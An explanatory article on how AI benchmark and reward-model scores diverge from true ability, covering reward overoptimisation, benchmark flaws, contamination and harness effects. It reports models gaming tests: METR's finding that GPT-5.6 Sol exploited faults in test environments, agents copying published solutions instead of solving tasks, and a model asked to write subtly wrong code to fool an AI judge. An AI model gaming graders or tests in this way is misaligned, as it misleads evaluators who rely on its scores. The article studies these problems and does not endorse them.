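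To express how hard they had optimised, they used the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the original system gives answer x with probability Q(x) and the optimised one with probability P(x), it is the sum over all answers of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-N selection it depends only on the number of answers and equals log N − (N − 1)/N, with natural logarithms. With d for the square root of the divergence, and with the starting quality set to zero, the gold score closely followed

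R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Quality rises at first at rate α, and the β term then pulls it down. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β).

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are not from the experiment, the peak is at d = 2.5. This is a divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers.

| Answers sampled | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
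| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The first hundred answers bring 94% of the possible gain, and the decline after the peak is slow because d grows slowly with the number of answers. Under this curve, stopping early therefore gives up little of the gain, while searching past the peak uses a great deal of computing power and makes the result slightly worse.

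Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. This makes it more credible than a curve fitted afterwards. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself to earn higher scores, followed a different curve, d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this curve also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. However, that study used the verdicts of another AI model, GPT-4, to measure true quality.

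The two constants roughly separate two of the forms. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal error, and they find that it shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger. They see regressional error in how far α falls below the slope of the proxy's own score. Suppose a developer divides reinforcement learning into k rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh judgements before each. Under some simplifying assumptions, the paper's formula then gains a term βd log k, while the α term doesn't change. Fresh judgements reduce extremal error because they cover the kinds of answer that the system has begun to produce, but they don't reduce this regressional shortfall.

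The curve is smooth only when averaged over many questions, as one of their examples shows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge", the right answer, when it had 10 answers to choose from. With 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, and with 30,000 one about a pothole. The gold model also scored the pothole answer slightly above the sponge, at 0.55 against 0.48, because the experiment's measure of true quality was itself a set of scores from a reward model. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since their setup leaves out any gap between judgements of quality and what people actually want. They used GPT-3 models in a single setting, so the form of the curve is more likely to carry over to current systems than its constants.

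### A test with a real answer

Reddy and Karmakar avoided the problem of an artificial gold standard by using computer programs, which a machine can run. Each of their 60 tasks had a hidden program made of four simple operations on whole numbers, such as doubling or squaring. A candidate's true quality was the share of eight test inputs for which it gave the right output. They compared two ways of choosing among N candidates. The first was to run every program. The second was to use a learned verifier, which scored each program without running it, based on its length and on which operations appeared in it, singly and in pairs.

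A randomly chosen program scored 0.08 on average. Choosing programs by running them raised the score steadily, to 0.83 with 2,048 candidates. With the learned verifier, true quality peaked near 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10, barely above the score for random choice, even as the verifier's scores kept rising.

The collapse did not recur when Reddy and Karmakar repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with about ten billion possible programs and criteria for success fixed in advance. The quality of a weak verifier's choices levelled off, at 0.19 with 256 candidates and 0.18 with 4,096, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A stronger verifier's choices kept improving. Both still fell further behind execution. The weak verifier's choices dropped from 94% to 32% of the quality that execution achieved, and the stronger verifier's dropped to 59%. The waste therefore seems more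 general than the collapse.

The same pair also used reinforcement learning to train a small language model that wrote Python programs. With a fixed reward model, the reward rose from 0.44 to 0.62, while the share of tests the programs passed rose to 0.62 and then fell to 0.06. When they updated the reward model every 25 steps with the results of running a tenth of the programs, the final pass rate was 0.40. When the updates instead used another AI model's judgments of a tenth of the programs, it was 0.29. Each setup was run only once. Even the run trained on real test results fell from a best of 0.69 to 0.46, so the proxy may not have caused all of the fall to 0.06.

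An imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every answer's true quality. All its ratings are wrong, but it ranks the answers perfectly, so more searching can only help. The paper also lists other shapes that researchers have derived, including an immediate decline and a decline followed by an improvement. The result depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation finds.

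An evaluator therefore has to compare results at several levels of effort to diagnose extremal error. When this error occurs, the proxy score keeps rising from 10 answers to 100 to 1,000 while an independent check levels off or falls. The evaluator can then stop near the independent check's peak or collect new judgements on the answers that the selection now favours. In the larger program experiment, 300 new labels on the programs the verifier had picked helped more than 3,000 labels on random programs did. This advantage disappeared when Reddy and Karmakar tried the method on real Python code with one verifier for all problems, and they could not explain why.

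### What heavy-tailed error changes

The regression formula assumed normal error, under which enormous errors almost never happen. They are still rare under a heavy-tailed distribution, but much less so. An error E is heavy-tailed if the probability that E exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, for every positive t, that probability multiplied by e^(tx) grows without limit as x grows.

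*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes how the expected quality of accepted answers changes as the score required for acceptance keeps rising. The score is V + E, where quality V and error E are assumed to be independent. If the error's tail is thin enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected quality ends up back at the average for all answers.

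An example with the earlier spreads of 5 for ability and 3 for error shows why. If the error is normal, a score 34 points above the mean consists on average of 25 points of ability and 9 of error, because two fairly large deviations together are more likely than one huge one. If the error is heavy-tailed, a single huge error is more likely, so almost all of a very high score is error and the answer is ordinary. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" therefore overstates the result, which is that extreme selection does no better than no selection. Quality falls below its starting point only if high error goes together with low quality, as it did for answer C in the example with three answers.

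El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the tail of the error distribution determines the outcome. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the goal has a heavier tail than the error. If a few answers are outstandingly good and the errors are modest, picking the top score is still a good way to find those answers.

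Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard in reinforcement learning. Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep the system close to its starting point, where they trust the reward model. Suppose one answer in a million wrongly earns a reward of 10,000. A system that learns to give that answer one time in a thousand raises its average reward by about 10, but its divergence is only about 0.006, so the penalty is very small. The other 999 answers need not have improved.

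Best-of-N selection is less exposed to this problem because it cannot make any answer more than N times as likely as before. Reaching a one-in-a-thousand answer therefore takes about 1,000 candidates and a divergence of 5.9. This fits the result in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) that best-of-N selection avoids the severe version of the problem for a broad family of reward distributions. It can still pick a bad answer, as it did in the program experiment.

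Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 responses from a language model, and searched directly for strings with extreme rewards. The rewards appeared to be light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random strings, and the strings from the direct search had rewards too low to justify their large divergence. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but it is little evidence about later ones. The independence assumption is a bigger weakness, since Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. A scorer probably makes its largest errors on particular kinds of answer, and those may well be the bad ones.

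The theorems about unlimited scores do not apply directly to an ordinary benchmark, because a percentage of correct answers cannot exceed 100. They apply better to measures with no natural ceiling, such as a reward model's rating or the factor by which a system speeds up a program. An evaluator who uses such a measure should plot the scores and inspect the highest ones by hand. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic outcome. Best-of-Tails, a method mentioned in *Whether or Where?* (2026), instead estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is and uses that to choose between bolder and more cautious selection.

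### Causal: raising the score without the ability

In the causal form, someone changes the system to raise the score, and the change bypasses the target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three routes. The simplest is to set the score directly, as when a teacher alters the grades. The second is to act on a step between the target and the score. For example, a capable model may tend to give well-organised explanations, which a grader rewards. If a developer trains the model to produce the layout alone, the layout no longer indicates capability. The third is to act on a common cause. Two school tests may correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, scores on both may rise, but one will then predict the other less well.

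The causal form can occur even when the original relationship was understood correctly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses a correct model of wind speed to place windmills. If the planner builds many in one area, they slow the wind, so the model no longer describes that area.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a language model system that had to find defects and explain its findings. One measure rated how well its explanations matched the expected ones. A change to the prompt, the instructions given to the model, raised that measure from 23.1% to 80.0% by getting the system to copy the expected vocabulary. Its precision in identifying defects did not improve.

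Researchers draw the line between the causal and regressional forms in different places. In an example from Gao and colleagues, long answers tend to be good only because informative answers are both long and good. If a reward model rewards length and a developer selects answers by its score, the answers get longer without getting better. Gao and colleagues class this as causal. By Manheim and Garrabrant's stricter definitions, it would be a worse case of the regressional or extremal form, because the developer has only selected among existing answers. It would become causal if the developer instructed the system to write longer answers. The stricter definition seems more useful to an evaluator because it separates a biased choice among answers from a change in how the system produces them.

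An evaluator can detect causal error by changing the suspected feature of an answer without changing its substance. If padding an answer raises its score, or a subtle mistake doesn't lower it, the scorer is responding to something other than quality. *Whether or Where?* describes such a test, PRM-BiasBench, for reward models that grade reasoning step by step. Some of the test's alterations to chains of reasoning preserved the meaning and others damaged it, and fluent but damaged steps could keep a high reward.

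Once the experiment has identified the feature, the evaluator should stop rewarding it and measure the result that matters, such as the number of real defects found. Adding more questions would not help, because a system that copies the right vocabulary has the same advantage on every one. Correcting for one feature may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes a correction for answer length that changed the results of training but did not cure overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. After any correction, the evaluator should check again whether higher scores bring better outcomes.

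### Adversarial: an agent with its own goal

The adversarial form requires a person or system that gains from a high score whether or not the target improves. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish between agents who already had a different goal and agents to whom the regulator gave a reason to chase the score. They name the second case after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The Texarkana contractors, who earned more when test scores rose, also belong here.

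An agent whose goal differs from the regulator's can cause harm without changing the measure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator's score is G + X, where G is the regulator's goal and X is an error. The agent chooses candidates with a large A × X, where A is the agent's own goal. Suppose a company wants customers to buy the models that are cheapest for it to run. It could build many versions and offer the cheap ones that happen to score well above their real ability. Customers who pick the highest score will tend to get a cheap model. Cheapness and error might be related among the versions on offer but not across all the versions built, so checking the scorer on a random sample of all of them would reveal no problem.

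In AI evaluation, the agent may be the model, the developer or the person who reports the result. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold once models could. Reddy and Karmakar tried to observe such manipulation by asking a language model to write subtly wrong code that an AI judge would approve. Most of the code was correct, so the attempt provides little evidence about whether a capable deceiver could fool the judge.

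In a more informative follow-up, they took 32 honest attempts at each problem and picked the one that the judge overrated most. The judge's scores for these programs exceeded their true quality by 0.53 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that selection, rather than persuasion, is the main danger for such judges. The figure probably overstates the danger in practice, because they used the true results to find the worst cases, whereas ordinary selection would use only the judge's score. But the experiment does show that a badly overrated answer is not evidence of an attempt to deceive.

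A gap that depends on what the agent knows and stands to gain is better evidence. An evaluator can compare scores on a test the developer knew about with scores on one it did not, or the developer's own figures with an outsider's. Noise would affect both alike. If scores are much higher on the known test than on an equally difficult unknown one, someone or something has adapted to the known test, though the comparison alone cannot show whether this was deliberate.

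In a simple model by You and colleagues, a researcher who reports results divides one unit of effort between real quality, which gets a share e, and appearances, which get the rest. The payoff is f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e), where f(e) is the reward for real quality, q is the probability that reviewers check the work properly, and γ is the return on appearances when they do not. The researcher shifts effort towards quality until a little more effort there would add as much to the payoff as the same effort spent on appearances, which is (1 − q)γ per unit. If even the first bit of real work would add less than that, the best choice is e = 0.

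For example, let f(e) = 2e − e² and γ = 2.5. If reviewers check 90% of papers, the researcher puts 87.5% of the effort into quality. If they check 50%, the share is 37.5%, and at 20% or below it is zero. Tools that make polished text easier to produce raise γ, so the same rate of checking leads to less effort on quality. The model leaves out professional pride and any special punishment for being caught, both of which would favour honest work, so the drop to zero is probably too pessimistic, but the direction of the effect is more plausible. You et al. mention a 2024 trial at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference of an AI assistant that checked papers against a list of requirements. The assistant improved compliance, but invented justifications could fool it.

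Because the agent can adapt, the remedies are to keep the questions secret, have people with no stake in the result run the test, or check an unpredictable sample of the work in full. A larger public test does not help much, because the agent can prepare for that too. Correcting the scorer once may not be enough either, since the agent can look for another weakness. Reddy and Karmakar simulated this with a search program that detected each update to the verifier and switched to programs the update had not covered. When they never updated the verifier, it overrated the search program's choices by an average of 0.26. When they ran a sample of those choices at regular intervals and retrained the verifier on the results, the overrating fell to 0.04. They did not test an opponent that learns over time how the checks work.

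## Checking how a benchmark score was obtained

Few readers of benchmark scores can rerun the tests, but they can often find out how a developer or test maker got the numbers. The first thing to check is the questions, because a bad one can distort every model's score. The next things to check are whether the model had already seen the questions, whether it did the task or merely satisfied the grader, and what harness and budget it had. The last is whether the models rank the same on new questions.

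### Faulty questions

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because some SWE-bench problems were impossible to solve. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were the cause.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. Most of the flaws they found made the tests too strict. In 35.5% of these problems, the tests required details of the original programmers' solution. One set of tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so a working program that used another name would fail. In another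 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the problem description didn't include. One problem described a single fault, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

Tests like these make scores too low. Of the 138 problems, 59.4% were flawed, which is 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If no honest solution can pass those 82, and the other 418 are sound, a perfect programmer would score 84%. A model that scores 80.9% passes about 405 problems, which is 97% of the sound ones if it passes no flawed ones. But if 31 of its passes were on flawed problems whose hidden requirements it had memorized in training, it solved only 374 of the 418 sound ones, or 89%, and its published score would be the same.

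The audit was unlikely to find many tests that were too lenient, because the team started from failures and a lenient test produces a pass. OpenAI had advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When OpenAI audited that benchmark, it found both tests that were too lenient and tests that were too strict. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those broken (27.4% of the 731), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

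Some SWE-bench Pro tests reject correct programs, and others check so little that an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers put tests of this second kind at 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents put them at 4.1%. The top score, 80.3%, means about 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks even if it solved every sound one. The engineers counted more broken tasks, which raises that minimum to 105. The model may have passed them because the tests were weak, because it guessed a requirement that the task left out, or because it remembered the original solution.

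A forum user who independently checked the whole set reports in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that 15% to 24% of the cases are unsolvable. This is roughly compatible with OpenAI's estimate, which also counts tasks that are too easy to pass.

Mathematics benchmarks have had similar trouble, even though their answers look easier to grade. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch said in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

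Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models scored higher on the corrected FrontierMath set and that their rankings stayed similar. The errors had therefore made the models look worse at mathematics than they were. FrontierMath scores from before June 2026 are not comparable with later ones, and a rise between the two may be due more to the corrections than to a better model.

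A single faulty question can noticeably change a model's score on a small benchmark. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch found a fault in one problem's grader and a wording error in another problem in January 2026. Tier 4, the hardest tier, had 50 problems at the time, so each was worth about two percentage points, as much as the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

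### Questions the model had seen

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. Test makers can help by putting a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can find and remove those files. But a search for exact matches misses paraphrases, translations and discussions of the answer, and a canary string doesn't help if someone copies the questions without it. Usually only the developer can search the data, so everyone else has to trust the result it reports.

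Outsiders can instead test what the model remembers. OpenAI did this on SWE-bench Verified with three models from different companies: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave GPT-5 each problem and its original solution, and let it question the three models for up to 15 turns. One AI judge rated how much specific information the three revealed, and in the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answer. All three models could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem's wording for some tasks.

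Such a positive result is strong evidence, because a model is unlikely to produce the exact wording of an obscure comment by chance. A negative result is much weaker evidence, since the model may have learned something useful from a text it can't recite, or the questioner may not have found the right prompt. The test also doesn't measure how much the exposure raised the score. OpenAI says models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but doesn't estimate how many points this added. Its published evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real programming ability.

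The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to declare the benchmark contaminated, since contamination can inflate the scores of its rivals, especially those with open models. The finding is more credible because OpenAI's own model had also memorized the answers.

Flawed questions can also reveal contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software might have it. A pass on a fair question doesn't show whether the model solved it or remembered the answer. A model could also pass a flawed question by a lucky guess, so 31 such passes are stronger evidence of contamination than one.

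Another approach is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall, as they did for GSM8K. But the new questions may be harder. Researchers once rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another collection of images, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models did worse on the new images, and the results suggested that the cause was slightly harder images rather than years of tuning to the old test sets. A drop on new questions is therefore good evidence of contamination only if researchers check difficulty separately, for example by testing people on both sets.

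Keeping the questions private helps, but it matters who has access. Epoch has published only 12 FrontierMath problems. OpenAI funded the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to a subset of it. This is relevant to anyone who uses FrontierMath to compare OpenAI's models with those of companies without such access, though it does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

### Practice for the type of test

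A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still prepare a model for the test by training it on many similar questions. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt call this training on the test task. They do not regard it as misconduct, but it makes comparisons between models unreliable. They argue that one family of models may seem better than another partly because it has had more practice, just as a pupil who has spent a year on past papers may outscore one who has never seen any. Contamination tests check for leaked questions, so they will not detect this kind of preparation.

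Their remedy, called train-before-test, is to give every model the same preparation before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tries a version based on reinforcement learning that needs no separate training examples. When models were tested directly, their rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, disagreed. The rankings agreed much better after equal preparation. Rankings on two benchmarks that already agreed still did so after the preparation.

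This suggests that unequal practice caused a good part of the disagreement. If the two benchmarks had ranked models differently because they measured different abilities, a little preparation should not have brought the rankings together. But train-before-test requires access to the model's training, which outsiders often lack with commercial systems. It also measures how well a model does after practice, so a customer who will use the model as it comes may care more about the direct score.

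### The task or the grader

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. In June 2026, METR (2026) used these tasks to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids.

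The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts:

| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The figures differ so much because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The result for a strong model depends heavily on the longest tasks, and there are few of them. If a handful of failures on those tasks become successes, the curve may not reach 50% until well past the longest task, where there is no data.

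None of these treatments fully solves the problem. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving it out is fair only if the tasks the model cheated on were typical of the rest. Here, leaving out these attempts also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

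METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems. It also thinks that how often a model cheats depends partly on prompts and the wording of tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

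METR had to decide what to do about cheating it had already found, but finding cheating is also difficult, particularly with AI agents, which can search the web, open files and run programs during a test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard called protocol validity. Under this standard, a score supports a claim about an ability only if the test's set-up makes that ability necessary for success. The set-up includes what the agent can see and change, what feedback it gets and how the grader awards credit.

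Their audit looks for three things in the record of a run. The set-up must have made a shortcut available, the shortcut must have affected the result, and the grader must have given credit for it. An agent that opens a file containing the answer but never uses it has not inflated its score. A grader that accepts invalid work, on the other hand, can inflate a score even when the agent was not trying to exploit anything. To measure the inflation, Shao and colleagues use

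G = S(exploit) − S(intended),

where the first term is the score with the shortcut and the second is the score on the same task without it. They can calculate G only when they have a trustworthy score without the shortcut, such as one from a rerun after someone has repaired the test.

An AI judge examined 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. On Frontier Science, a benchmark of scientific problems, it considered the scores of 331 of 494 passing runs (67.0%) misleading. In most of these runs, the agent had found the paper the problem came from and copied its solution. Models from two different developers did this at similar rates, which suggests the cause lies more in the benchmark's set-up than in a quirk of one model. In a subset labelled by people, runs that closely matched the source had an average score of 0.850, and the others averaged 0.403. The gap G was therefore 0.447, more than half of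 the higher score.

Frontier Science had an unusually high rate of misleading runs. The only other benchmark with a rate above 21.7% was AutoLab, where 24 of 36 runs were misleading, and five benchmarks had no misleading runs. Four of those five are internal test suites, which are harder for outsiders to examine. Shao and colleagues also picked the runs from five benchmarks because they looked suspicious, so the rates for those runs don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole. The judge also made mistakes. Among 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, it caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions. Because it missed more cases than it wrongly flagged, the 67.0% figure may be too low.

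Whether finding a published answer counts as cheating depends on what the score is supposed to show. A company that wants a research assistant may be pleased with an agent that finds the right paper and reports its result accurately. The score misleads only when someone uses it as evidence that the agent can work out the answer independently. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied existing solutions instead of solving the tasks. In both cases the final answers looked fine, and people could tell only from the records of the runs how the models had got them. When a developer publishes a score without such records, readers have to assume that someone has checked how the model got its answers.

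### Harness and budget

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both were for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

The difference came from the harness, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses a long history into a shorter one. ARC Prize ran both harnesses with several settings for how much reasoning the model does:

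| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |

The two headline scores are the best that ARC Prize observed on each harness, and they come from different effort settings. The score depended heavily on effort with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, which also had a lower total cost at every setting. At low effort, changing only the harness changed the score by about 80 points.

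ARC Prize says that the harnesses measure different things. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% can be compared with other models' scores because they were all tested under the same minimal conditions. With the memory features its maker designed for it, the model scored 99.9%, which is closer to the performance a customer would get. The higher score does not show how far the model is ahead of its rivals, because they took the standard test without their own makers' features.

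Many people compared the wrong numbers anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, and news reports compared this with Astra's 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage did so. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, a difference of 55 points instead of 92, which is still a very large improvement.

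OpenAI had argued before the launch that the Standard harness underestimated its models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the game's history once the record grew too long. With the reasoning preserved and the history summarised, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI recommends these settings for comparing models because its customers use them. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should solve the games without such help.

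Both positions are reasonable, but they suit different readers. Testing each model with the features its own provider offers is more useful to someone choosing a product, since that is how people will use it. Researchers studying whether one model has learned to do more than another have more reason to prefer the minimal harness. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the settings that produce the higher score, but its explanation of why they help is plausible, and ARC Prize's later results support it.

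The model's budget is also worth checking. In FrontierMath, Epoch lets a model run Python code and gives it at most a million tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, counting both what it reads and what it writes. The model must submit an answer once it has used 660,000. A developer that runs the same problems with a larger budget or better tools may report a higher score for the same model.

The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.3 and five attempts, this is 83%, and a developer could truthfully report that the model solved such problems within five attempts at that rate. But a user who can't tell which answers are correct and picks one at random will be right only 30% of the time.

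### Rankings on fresh questions

New questions can show whether a model's lead depends on the old ones, but they are expensive. *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports estimates by Nick Heiner, an engineer at the data company Surge AI. He estimates that a good benchmark for coding agents needs about 1,000 tasks, each requiring 60 hours of engineering work. At American salaries, this comes to nearly $15 million. He expects about a third of the tasks to need replacing every year, which would cost another $5 million.

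Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend public and philanthropic funding for this kind of work outside the leading AI companies. They suggest monthly updates, questions that a program generates at the time of the test, and hidden test sets with strict access controls. (Language models drafted most of their report, with humans directing and fact-checking.) But when test problems are secret, fewer people can find mistakes in them. Almost all of FrontierMath's problems were private, and 42% of them turned out to need correction or removal.

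Benchmarks have been useful even though their scores can go wrong in many ways. Moritz Hardt, one of the three researchers who studied training on the test task, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) sets out the case against them, including that they narrow research, encourage gaming and distort the picture of ability, especially in comparisons between people and machines. The case for them is that they can rank models correctly even when the scores are wrong.

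The best evidence comes from ImageNet. Accuracy fell on the rebuilt test set, but models that had done better on the old images also tended to do better on the new ones, by even larger margins. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a text on Hardt's book from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a more severe test called ImageNot. Researchers built a dataset the same size as ImageNet from noisy web material and made it as different from ImageNet as they could. They then trained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. ImageNet could still rank models after years of competition had made it a target, contrary to Strathern's version of Goodhart's law.

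The formula R = V + b helps explain this, where R is the reported score, V is the true value and b is the gap between them. If model A is truly better than model B, it will also have the higher reported score as long as its real lead, V(A) − V(B), exceeds the difference between the gaps, b(B) − b(A). If both models have the same gap, it cancels out and the order is correct, however wrong the scores are. In the ImageNet period, researchers mostly trained on the same images and tested in the same way, so the gaps were probably similar.

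Developers of language models choose their own training data, and their models differ in how much of a benchmark they have seen and how much practice they have had. Suppose model A has a true score of 70 and gains 2 points from exposure, while model B has a true score of 66 and gains 8. B will then rank ahead of A, 74 to 72. Using a different harness for each model can also reverse their order, as can chance alone when the models are very close.

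For language models, a ranking is most trustworthy when the sources of error affect every model about equally. FrontierMath seems to have met this condition in one respect, since correcting its faulty problems raised the scores but left the rankings similar. Train-before-test tries to create the condition by equalising the models' practice. The condition fails when one developer has had access to the questions, when one model exploits a weak grader more often, or when the scores come from different harnesses. Even a correct ranking can't show whether the top model is good enough to rely on, because that depends on the absolute score, which doesn't carry over well from one set of questions to another.

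## Comparing scores with usefulness at work

To find out whether a model is good enough for a particular job, someone has to evaluate its work on that job. The people who would use a model's output can judge it. Researchers can give a tool to some workers and not to others, then compare what the two groups achieve. An organisation that already uses the tool can check whether the extra output leads to products that people use. Much of the evidence so far comes from programming, where ordinary software records each step of the work.

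### Judgement by the people who need the work

A code change has to do more than pass tests, which is all SWE-bench requires, to be accepted into a real project. A programmer submits the change as a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the program. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed.

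The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing which changes came from people. They accepted only 68% of these. METR treated this as a measure of how much reviewers' verdicts vary, and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, acceptance was 35 percentage points below the automated score before this adjustment and 24 points below after it.

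Some rejected changes didn't fix the fault or broke other code, while others worked but fell short of the project's standards, for example by being verbose. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 problems and its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 51, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more changes from Opus than from Sonnet. Most of the improvement in test results came from changes that would previously have failed the tests and now failed only on code quality.

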